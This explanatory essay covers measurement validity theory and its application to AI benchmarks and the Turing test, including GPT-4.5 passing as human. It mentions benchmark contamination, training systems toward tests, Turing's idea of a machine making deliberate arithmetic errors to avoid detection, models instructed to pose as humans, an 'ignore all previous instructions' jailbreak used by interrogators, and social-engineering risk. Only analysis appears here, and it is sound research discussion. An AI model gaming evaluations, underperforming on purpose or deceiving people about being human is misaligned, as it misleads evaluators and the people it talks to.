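# When passing an intelligence test stops measuring intelligence

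## What it means for a test to measure intelligence

A test of machine intelligence is a procedure for judging how capable an AI system is from what it does under set conditions. Alan Turing proposed the best-known one in 1950, a written conversation in which a machine tries to pass for a person. Researchers have since used logic puzzles, professional exams and paid freelance projects. AI systems now pass many of these tests, but observers often disagree about whether a pass is evidence of intelligence. Some think it is, while others reply that the system has satisfied the scoring rule but still lacks the ability the designers meant to test.

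Psychologists have had this dispute about people for much longer. Intelligence can't be observed directly in pupils or machines, so anyone comparing two pupils has to use something observable, such as their written answers. The theory of validity is the study of when that substitution is sound, and most of its vocabulary applies to machines with little change.

An experimenter cannot see how hungry a rat is, but she can count the hours since it last ate. Hunger is the construct, the unobservable property she wants to measure. The count of hours is its operationalization, the concrete procedure and scoring rule that stand in for the construct. Two animals can get the same score but differ in the construct. If two rats eat at noon, and one sleeps until six while the other runs in a wheel, both score six hours, though the runner is surely hungrier. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*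 (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) argues that a researcher who means by hunger a need of the body's tissues will not accept elapsed time as the same thing, because it ignores the energy an animal has spent. An IQ test is related to intelligence in roughly the same way, as a measurable stand-in for a property that cannot be observed directly.

### The network of expected relations

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl noted that some tests are fairly easy to validate. An employer who has applicants manipulate blocks wants to predict how well they will work, and he can compare their scores with their later work. A teacher who sets a spelling test can draw the words systematically from the list that the class had to learn. Validation is harder when nobody accepts any single outcome or list of tasks as a full definition of the property being tested. General intelligence is such a property,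 since no school grade, salary or puzzle score settles who has more of it. A test of it needs construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading the scores as a measure of the property, or construct.

Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from the system of laws in which it occurs, which they called a nomological network. These laws connect observable things with each other, constructs with observable things, and constructs with each other. We have reason to trust a test when its scores relate to other measurements as the network predicts.

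People first accepted the thermometer because its readings agreed with their sense of which objects were hotter. A column of mercury does not look like heat, but its height matched what people felt, different observers agreed on the reading, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same mark. By the time the kinetic theory of gases explained why the mercury expands, people trusted the thermometer over their sense of touch. Cronbach and Meehl saw a parallel in intelligence testing. Alfred Binet's early scale won acceptance because its scores agreed with schoolteachers' judgments. By 1955, a psychologist who met a child with an IQ of 135 and three teachers who thought the child stupid would trust the score and ask what had misled the teachers.

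Their main worked example is a hypothetical test whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Now suppose the scores also correlate at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and at .68 with an established anxiety scale. Agreement among measures that should reflect the same construct is convergent evidence. Suppose also that the scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which should correlate with ambition. The absence of a correlation that a rival explanation implies is discriminant evidence. Predictive evidence comes from comparing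 scores with a later outcome, as when a test in September forecasts marks in June.

Convergent evidence is easy to collect but weak without discriminant evidence, because educated people's scores on almost any two tests will correlate to some extent. Cronbach and Meehl also wanted testers to state a degree of validity, and showed how to put rough bounds on it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates at .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 percent of the creativity test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at .60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then perhaps 36 percent or more is relevant. Creativity would then account for between 36 and 84 percent of the reliable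 variation, though the lower figure is tentative because the test and the laboratory problem might share some of the irrelevant variation.

Few researchers validate their tests this way. Schimmack concludes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is therefore unknown. A human test given to a machine may never have been fully validated on humans.

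### Two ways for a test to fail

Samuel Messick, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, reworked the theory of validity in a 1989 chapter and restated it in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a test score. The same test can therefore support one interpretation of its scores but not another.

Messick named two threats to validity and held that both are present in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct, the quality it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. It can lower or raise scores. A history exam written in difficult prose lowers the marks of pupils who know the history but read poorly. A reading-comprehension passage raises the marks of pupils who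 already know it by heart, and a sight-reading exam raises the mark of a pianist who happens to have practised the chosen piece for months.

AI researchers call the pianist's case contamination, which means that a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them. Language models learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the web, where people post exam questions with their answers. A model trained on an item may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. Its score then reflects both ability and recall, in proportions that can't be determined from the score alone. Contamination varies in degree, since the training data may contain the question and its answer word for word, a paraphrase, or several hundred questions from the same template with different numbers. Searching the data for exact copies finds only the word-for-word case. Other flaws hide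 ability that a model does have. For example, a model that solves a problem loses the mark if it writes the answer in a form the marking program cannot read.

People can disagree about what is irrelevant to a test. Messick's example is the ability to communicate mathematical ideas. A tester might treat it as noise in a test of mathematical knowledge, but as part of the target in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers called mathematical power. Many arguments about AI tests depend on a similar choice. Someone who thinks of intelligence as learning new things quickly will discount a vast memory for facts, while someone who thinks of it as getting things done will count that memory, so they can agree on every score and still disagree about what a pass means.

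### From a score to a decision

Messick's framework gives a tester little help in deciding which weakness to examine first. Michael Kane, another testing theorist, addressed this by breaking validation into the steps of a validity argument, which is the chain of inferences from an observed score to a claim about capability and then to a decision. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains the approach for people who train and examine doctors. Kane divided the chain into four inferences. The table applies them to an invented case in which a language model answers 200 questions from a medical licensing exam and a hospital considers letting it advise patients.

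| Inference | What the tester assumes | How it could fail for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The score captures what the model did | The marking program rejects correct answers in an unexpected format |
| Generalization | The score reflects performance on all questions of this kind | The 200 questions lean toward cardiology, the model's best subject |
| Extrapolation | Test performance reflects performance in real life | Patients describe symptoms vaguely and leave out what matters |
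| Decision | That performance justifies the action | The advice is usually good, but the rare errors do more harm than the rest does good |

Strong evidence for one step of the argument does not make up for weak evidence at another. A thousand extra exam questions would make the generalization safer but would not support the extrapolation. Cook and Hatala give a medical example of an argument that fails at the last step. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it often gives high readings in men without cancer, leads to needless biopsies, and finds cancers whose treatment often does not help the patient. The test remains useful for monitoring a cancer that doctors have already diagnosed and treated.

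Cook and Hatala add that, strictly speaking, validity evidence applies only to the purpose, context and group of learners it came from. An exam board may have excellent evidence that its questions identify competent doctors, but all of it comes from human candidates who also spent years on hospital wards. The exam never had to test what they learned there.

### Whether the property must exist

This account so far does not require intelligence to exist as a single thing inside the test-taker. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) regard that as its central mistake. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. In *Validity and Truth*, they express the same idea by saying that an IQ test is valid for intelligence if and only if it is true that IQ scores measure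 intelligence. On this view, validity is a fact about the test, whereas Messick treated it as a judgment about how people interpret the scores.

Correlations alone might not be enough to show that a test measures something. Across a primary school, children with bigger shoes know more words. Shoe size also correlates with reading and arithmetic, and it predicts next year's vocabulary, so it fits rather well into a network of relations around vocabulary. But it does not measure vocabulary, because learning words does not make feet grow. Shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase as children get older. A defender of Cronbach and Meehl can fairly answer that a fuller network would reveal this, since the correlation should mostly vanish among children of the same age, but that requires someone to think of including age.

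The two camps are closer in practice than in principle. Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study how the attribute produces the scores. Cronbach and Meehl had already recommended watching people as they work through a test, and Messick thought direct study of the processes behind the answers might be the most illuminating evidence. The disagreement is harder to set aside when the test-taker is a machine. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies the causal condition to language models. It notes that researchers can reasonably assume that people have traits such as anxiety or conscientiousness, but can't assume that a statistical model does. If "intelligence" in a machine is only a convenient summary of many separate skills, then on Borsboom's view no test measures it, even if the scores predict other scores well.

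Many decisions about AI don't require settling that question. A developer who wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network needs a forecast that holds outside the test. The causal view is still useful here, because a forecast based on past correlations may fail when conditions change, and knowing what produced the scores is the best protection against that.

### Why a human test may not carry over to machines

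In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and later work has confirmed this many times. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the usual estimate that a single statistical factor accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores across a set of different tests. Short intelligence tests depend on this correlation. A few dozen puzzles can indicate how someone will cope with a new job because people who are good at the puzzles tend to be good at other mental tasks too. The correlation was found in people, and it need not hold for anything else that can solve the puzzles.

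An early example is the program in Sanghi and Dowe (2003), *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, which had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. On some tests it scored above the human average of 100 (Dowe and Hernandez Orallo, 2012, *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*). It relied on the fact that most IQ questions come in a few formats, such as filling in a missing letter or number. A person with the same score could probably learn to run a shop, but nobody would expect the program to do so. Other researchers gave a child's IQ test to ConceptNet 4, an AI system for common-sense knowledge. Its average score was that of a young child, with good marks for vocabulary and very poor ones for "why" questions (UIC Today, *Artificial intelligence no match for 4-year-old*). Robert Sloan, who co-wrote the study, said that in a child so wide a spread "might be a symptom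 that something was wrong".

Modern language models are far more capable than either system, but they too can have profiles that no healthy person has. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 classic psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The models repeated nine-digit lists correctly 75 percent of the time, against 33 percent for people. Asked to repeat three digits backwards, they managed 61 percent, against 96 percent for people. In the Stroop task, where the test-taker must name a colour and ignore a conflicting colour word, the conflict cut the models' accuracy from 93 to 56 percent and people's only from 98 to 93. The digits stayed visible to the models throughout, so they only had to copy the nine-digit list, while people had to remember it. *CogBattery* therefore warns against treating that result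 as a measure of memory capacity, and the warning applies to other tasks too. The study left out the strongest closed models of 2026, which may well do better, so the exact gaps matter less than the fact that models did better than people on some tasks and worse on others.

Across models, scores on the large AI benchmarks do rise and fall together, and more tightly than human test scores, so by Spearman's criterion machines have more general intelligence than people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75 percent of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models to one factor, and Krakauer finds 90 percent across five benchmarks and 19 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier studies in which scores were also broadly positively correlated.

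This is partly the shoe-size problem again, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, just as older children are better than younger ones. When Krakauer removes the steady improvement over time, the single factor still accounts for 77 percent, so time explains only some of the pattern. Krakauer also notes that developers train their models on overlapping data and optimise them against known benchmarks, a feedback loop that human testing lacks. The factor's share may also be falling. On four benchmarks it was 92 percent among eight models from the year after March 2023 and 64 percent among four models from after September 2024, when models trained for long reasoning appeared, though four models are too few to establish a trend. These studies support predicting performance on one benchmark from performance on another. For work that no benchmark resembles, they offer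 much less evidence than the long record connecting human test scores with school and job performance.

The formal version of the worry is measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare a human test on a language model to a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm: the device may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. In the standard model, the score X on a test item is

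X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the test-taker's level of the construct, λ is how strongly the item responds to it, α is a fixed offset and ε is noise. The test is invariant between two groups if test-takers with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. If α or λ differs between people and models, equal scores need not mean equal levels of the construct.

This condition can fail badly with questionnaires. Psychologists often include an item and its reverse, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and expect people who agree with one to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) reports that scores on the two kinds of item correlated between −.69 and −.82 in people and between +.61 and +.81 in language models. The models tended to agree with both. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports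 a similar problem with a standard personality inventory, on which three models' answers lacked the five-factor structure that human answers show.

These tests, however, measure personality and values, and have no wrong answers. Being agreeable does not help a model solve an algebra problem, so the figures may not apply to tests of ability. Some researchers also think strict invariance is too much to require. *GYROval* notes that one widely used index of human values fails it across countries, and that the index's creator rejects the requirement. Claiming only that a model can answer this kind of question does not require invariance, but anyone who claims that a model's score means what the same score means in a person has to supply evidence of it.

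### What training toward a test does to a pass

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, but teachers knew the problem long before. Cronbach and Meehl discuss it using the example of coaching. A test that responds to coaching is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching also improves a pupil's schoolwork, but it is a poor measure if only the test score rises.

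Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how large the damage can be. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Take 1,000 AI systems, of which 100, or 10 percent, have some capability. The test passes 90 percent of the capable systems and 5 percent of the incapable ones. Then 90 capable systems pass, and so do 45 of the 900 incapable ones. The probability that a system which passed is capable is

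P(capable | pass) = 90 / (90 + 45) = 67%

A pass has raised the probability from 10 percent to 67. Now suppose that developers train their systems toward the test, and that this lifts the pass rate of incapable systems to 60 percent without giving any of them the capability. The same 90 capable systems pass, along with 540 incapable ones:

P(capable | pass) = 90 / (90 + 540) = 14%

The questions and the pass mark are the same as before, and capable systems do exactly as well on them. A pass has nonetheless lost nearly all its value as evidence, because its weight depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, which has dropped from 18 to 1.5. Announcements of a pass usually give the score and seldom estimate how often a system without the capability would have reached it. (What a failed test implies depends on the same two rates, read from the other side.)

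Training toward a test can also teach the capability, as Cronbach and Meehl's good coaching does. If the same training made 400 of the 1,000 systems capable, and 60 percent of the remaining 600 still passed without the capability, 360 capable systems and 360 incapable ones would pass, so the probability that a passing system is capable would be 50 percent. Well over half of all systems pass in both versions, so evidence from outside the test is needed to determine whether training taught the skill or mostly taught the test.

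### Three changes that people confuse

A rising pass rate can also come from the test itself, and a pass can lose its meaning even when the pass rate doesn't change. Suppose that far more learner drivers pass their test than ten years ago, but the roads are no safer. Perhaps examiners have made the test easier by dropping the hill start and forgiving a stalled engine, so many who failed ten years ago would pass today. Or perhaps the rules are the same, but driving schools have worked out the examiners' routes and rehearse them street by street, so learners are better prepared for the test than for driving elsewhere. Even if neither the test nor the learners change, employers may start to treat an ordinary licence as proof that its holder can drive a lorry over a mountain road in snow, which the test doesn't measure.

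Comparing an AI test's conditions with the original ones can show whether the test has become easier. These conditions include how long the conversation lasts, who judges it, how many attempts the system gets, and where the pass mark lies. Designers can also make a test harder by tightening the conditions after an early pass. The comparison does not detect fitting, because fitting leaves the conditions unchanged. A better check for fitting is a set of new, equally hard questions that the developers could not have seen. A system that has the ability should score about as well on these as on the original questions, and a steep fall suggests contamination or narrow training.

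Neither check detects when people start to claim that a test measures more than was first claimed for it. That shows only in what they write about the scores. Sühr and colleagues trace an example in AI benchmarks. Early image collections such as ImageNet were described as datasets or databases for checking a program's accuracy. In 2020 the MMLU paper said that its multiple-choice exam, which covers subjects including law and chemistry, measured knowledge a model had acquired in training. By 2024 the paper introducing its successor, MMLU-Pro, described MMLU and two other benchmarks as measures of general intelligence, a claim that the creators of those three had never made.

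## The Turing test, from Turing's rules to GPT-4.5

Alan Turing left many of the conditions open when he proposed his test in 1950. Since then, organisers have made it easier and then harder, programmers have built chatbots to suit particular versions of it, and people have drawn very different conclusions from a pass. Much of the argument over which machines have passed is therefore about which version counts.

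### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and has to decide which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

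The standard for the machine was therefore how well a man does in the same role. Researchers now call this a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. If e is the share of games in which interrogators decide wrongly, the machine does well when

e(machine) ≥ e(man)

If men fooled interrogators in 40 percent of games, the machine would have to fool them in 40 percent too. Later in the paper Turing gave the woman's part to a man, and most researchers since have ignored the players' sex. In their version, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human, and the interrogator decides which one is.

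Turing's sample questions went well beyond small talk. The interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness (Turing's term for the player being questioned) declines, saying it never could write poetry. Given a chess problem, the witness finds the mate after 15 seconds. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, it waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing does not comment on the error, but he writes later that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise give it away.

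His longest example is an oral exam on a sonnet that opens with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison, the witness answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Turing noted that examiners use this kind of questioning to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Such questioning is also the best argument for his test, because an interrogator can follow up any answer and move to almost any subject, so a program with a few prepared tricks should soon run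 out of them.

Turing admitted that the game might be unfair to machines. A man who pretended to be a machine would fail at once, because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in a way very unlike human thought. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. On his account, passing is evidence of thinking, but a machine that fails might still think.

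### How a forecast became a pass mark

In the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Contest organisers later took from this a five-minute time limit and a pass mark of 30 percent wrong identifications.

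The philosopher Jack Copeland considers it a misreading to treat 30 percent as the pass mark, as Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues report in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025). He holds that Turing was predicting how far computers would get, not saying how to score the game. The evidence favours Copeland. Turing proposed comparing two error rates and gave no fixed number for passing. In 1952 he also said that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed. If 30 percent had been the pass mark, he would have predicted a pass for about 2000 and then, two years later, put it off until after 2050. He may have changed his mind, but it is simpler to suppose that he saw 30 percent as progress towards a pass, since an interrogator who is right in 70 percent of games can still tell a machine from a person fairly well.

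### Easier and harder versions

The judge also affects how hard the test is. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, contrasts an ordinary person having a friendly chat with an AI expert who probes for weaknesses, and concludes that there is no single Turing test. He would rather ask whether a system has consistently passed many versions before many judges. Turing said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines, but he did not say how hard they should try, and judges who gain nothing by being right may not try very hard.

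The number of players also matters. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single witness and decides whether it is a person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) say the three-party game is probably harder for a machine because the judge can compare it directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. A two-party judge lacks that information and may call nearly everyone human, so a machine's score can mislead unless it is compared with the score for real people. In an earlier two-party study from the same group, judges took GPT-4 for a person in 54 percent of five-minute conversations, but they took real people for people in 67 percent.

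A machine can also pose as someone judges expect to give strange answers. In 1972 researchers showed doctors transcripts of conversations, some with Parry, a chatbot that behaved like a paranoid patient. The doctors had difficulty telling which transcripts were Parry's. Suspicious or irrelevant replies that would expose most programs were what the doctors would expect from a paranoid patient.

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest Hugh Loebner started in 1991, at first set most of these conditions in the machines' favour. According to Temtsin and colleagues, it used the two-party format, and judges could ask about only one topic, chosen by the contestant. They ranked the contestants by how human they seemed. The best program won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars, and Loebner offered $100,000 for a program that passed outright. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *Lessons from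 a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), argued that the competition had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful outcome, and that the technology of the time was not ready for it. The topic restriction damaged the test's validity most. The first winner's topic was "whimsical conversation", which makes almost any reply acceptable, and judges could not move between subjects such as sonnets and chess.

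The organisers later tightened the rules, partly because some chatbots were getting better at the game without showing any capacity for thought. From 1994 a program could win $25,000 by convincing half the jury. The $100,000 prize now required passing a Total Turing Test, in which the machine also needs a robotic body. The contest adopted the three-party format in 2004 and took place for the last time in 2019.

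The best-known claim of a pass from this period came from a different contest, held by the University of Reading in 2014. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled the judges 33 percent of the time, and the organisers announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. By then the public had come to treat Turing's forecast as the rule for passing. The Daily Dot, for example, described the test as fooling judges more than 30 percent of the time in five-minute conversations. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and Copeland suggested that this may have made judges more tolerant of its limited conversation, since such a boy might well know little and write poor English. Under Turing's own comparison, 33 percent would be a pass only if men imitating women fooled judges no more often.

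The Daily Dot then asked whether Mitchell Kapor, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, now owed the futurist Ray Kurzweil $20,000. In 2002 Kapor had bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil did not claim the money. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found Goostman lacking, published a transcript of a conversation with it, and expected a long period of dubious claims.

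KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out rules for the bet that are much stricter than Reading's. In each trial, three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours. A session includes at least three trials. All the candidates may invent a life story. For the computer to pass, at least two of the three judges must declare it human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people.

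In Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), Kapor argues that people learn mainly from experience, much of it bodily and never written down. A clever judge would therefore expose a machine that had learned from books by asking about such experience. Kurzweil replies that written language can express all human thought, and that no set of tricks would let a machine pass a properly designed test without fully human-level intelligence. He adds that the machine has the harder task because it must invent a consistent human past, while people can use their own.

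The bet is still open. AI systems have since passed shorter versions of the test, but nobody appears to have held a session under these rules. Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asks whether a machine will win the bet for Kurzweil. Forecasters there have put the chance at 85 percent. Metaculus also uses Turing-test conditions in questions about general AI.

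### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The strongest evidence that a machine has passed the test comes from work Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen did at the University of California San Diego. They posted a first version in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in May 2026 with a further experiment.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and, as a separate replication, 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds in random order, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator typed messages of up to 300 characters to a person and an AI system on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose which one was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The software assigned roles and AI systems at random, and it delayed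 each AI message according to its length so that speed would not reveal the machine. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played under two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose these two models and this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

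The older GPT-4o received only the basic prompt. The last AI witness was ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitates a psychotherapist by applying fixed rules to what the user types. A model could win half its games because it imitates a person perfectly or because the interrogators are picking at random. ELIZA was a control for the second possibility, since interrogators who can reliably spot it are not picking at random.

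The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI system over the real person.

| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

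Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50 percent. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate was significantly above 50 percent in both groups. The evidence for LLaMa is weaker. It beat chance on Prolific, but among undergraduates it won only 49 of 108 games. Although that is not significantly below 50 percent, a rough 95 percent interval runs from 36 to 55 percent, so the undergraduates may have been able to tell it from a person to some extent.

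With the basic prompt, undergraduates judged both models to be human significantly less often than chance, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The undergraduates may have been better judges because they shared a campus with the human witness and could ask about its slang and lunch spots. They also asked more logic and maths questions than the Prolific workers, who were more likely to ask about emotions or try to get the witness to say something taboo.

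Few interrogators questioned the witnesses as Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 percent, but they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27 percent) or how the conversation flowed (23 percent), and some said they just had a feeling. Interrogators who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were not consistently more accurate.

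Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a jailbreak, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or about human experiences were among the least effective. This last result counts against Kapor's argument, at least in short conversations. People may never write down everything they know about having a body, but they have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, and models learn from that text.

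The published version added an experiment with 15-minute games to address the objection that five minutes is too short. In it, 205 Prolific participants played 396 games, and nobody could end a game early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games and LLaMa won 56 percent, while ELIZA won 17 percent. GPT-5 and LLaMa both passed because neither was significantly below chance, and GPT-5 was just about significantly above it.

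The drop from GPT-4.5's 76 percent on Prolific to GPT-5's 59 percent can't be attributed to the extra time, because the model changed too. LLaMa allows a fairer comparison, since the model and the website stayed the same. Its win rate fell from 65 to 56 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Tripling the time therefore did not let interrogators reliably identify the models, though it may have helped a little. Jones and Bergen did not repeat the longer test with undergraduates, who had been the better judges. They suggest that future studies try experts, rewards for correct answers, practice with feedback, and conversations of an hour or more.

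### A stricter version that GPT-4-Turbo failed

Temtsin and colleagues had reached the opposite result with an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, in an experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They set out to follow Turing's instructions more closely than anyone had before. The contestants and the interrogator sat in separate rooms, and the interrogator had no time limit. The team also ran the game in which a man imitates a woman. Most researchers leave it out, but Turing's comparison needs it as a human baseline. After exclusions, they had 37 trials of each game.

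Interrogators picked out the computer in 97 percent of trials, all but one, but picked out the man in only 43 percent. In the notation above, e(machine) was 3 percent and e(man) was 57 percent, so GPT-4-Turbo failed by a wide margin. The human baseline did not differ significantly from 50 percent, which supports Jones and Bergen's choice of 50 percent as the pass mark and makes Reading's 30 percent look far too low.

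Temtsin and colleagues argue that the five-minute limit was a large part of why machines passed earlier tests. Their games against the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, and the games between a man and a woman lasted 24. Only 4 of the 74 trials ended within five minutes, so people evidently want more time than most studies give them. But game length did not predict whether the interrogator was right, and models later passed a 15-minute version of Jones and Bergen's test. The time limit therefore probably explains little of the gap between the two studies.

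The model and its instructions are more likely causes. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and the Canterbury prompt was quite different from Jones and Bergen's persona. It had the model play a student who wrote in formal language, in at most two sentences, with frequent grammatical mistakes, which is an odd way for a student to chat. It also called for a pause before each answer, which a prompt can't make a language model do. Nobody has run GPT-4.5 or a newer model with a good persona under the Canterbury rules, so how much each difference contributed is unknown. The result shows that GPT-4-Turbo was easy to detect with that prompt, but it does not refute a later pass by a different model. Temtsin and colleagues say that progress in the field will require regular retesting.

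### Intelligence or humanlikeness

Some researchers take passes like GPT-4.5's as signs of intelligence, and others argue that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. Turing reasoned that if people can't tell a machine from a person in conversation, they have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

The theory of construct validity suggests that if the score measures intelligence, a large difference in intelligence should change it and an unrelated change should not. Jones and Bergen's results meet neither condition. GPT-4o can write computer programs and answer exam questions in many subjects, yet it did no better than a program from 1966 that can do neither. GPT-4.5 went from 36 to 73 percent when the prompt gave it a character to play, although the model was the same. In Messick's terms, the score contains a lot of construct-irrelevant variance. The test also suffered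 from construct underrepresentation, because interrogators rarely asked about knowledge or reasoning. Turing's rules allow questions on anything from sonnets to chess, but the test covers only what the judges choose to ask.

Jones and Bergen argue that the persona prompt does not undermine the pass, because every AI system needs some kind of instructions and a developer could train the same behaviour into the model without a prompt. They also point out that the machine competes against a real person in every game. To win half the time, it must seem more human than half of its opponents, which they think it can't do by superficial tricks alone.

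This is correct but incomplete. Adding slang to ELIZA would not let it follow a conversation for 15 minutes, so a system that passes must have a good command of language and of how people behave in conversation. Those are real abilities, and no machine had them to this degree in 2014. But the opponent's performance also limits what a win can show. Beating a student who is excellent at physics in a contest of small talk shows only that the winner is good at small talk.

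Bergen similarly says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. He suggests that in 1950, a lack of intelligence would have been the most obvious sign that an interrogator was talking to a machine. Now that machines can answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, interrogators look for other differences.

Humanlikeness is a better description of what the test measures, but GPT-4.5's result doesn't quite fit it either, because it is hard to see how a machine could be more like a human than humans are. Jones and Bergen argue that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a person and their own idea of an AI. A model can match their idea of a person better than a real undergraduate does. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect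 from an AI. Scores could therefore change as people's expectations change, even if the models and the rules stay the same.

It is also odd to call GPT-4.5 indistinguishable from a person, because interrogators who are wrong 73 percent of the time are picking up a real difference between the witnesses and misreading it. If they had reversed every verdict, they would have been right 73 percent of the time. LLaMa's 56 percent is much closer to the 50 percent expected if interrogators couldn't tell the witnesses apart. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ from one another too, and that some people would probably beat others at the game just as reliably. They add that the human witnesses might have caught up with GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old as well.

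The test is most convincing as a measure of whether a system can pass for a person in a short written conversation. Jones and Bergen mention that such a system could be used for social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving up information or access, and could replace people in jobs that consist of brief exchanges. The test closely resembles these situations. It may understate the risk, because the interrogators knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine, and people chatting online usually have no such warning. Fifteen minutes of conversation is much weaker evidence of whether a system could carry out a fraud that depends on weeks of building trust.

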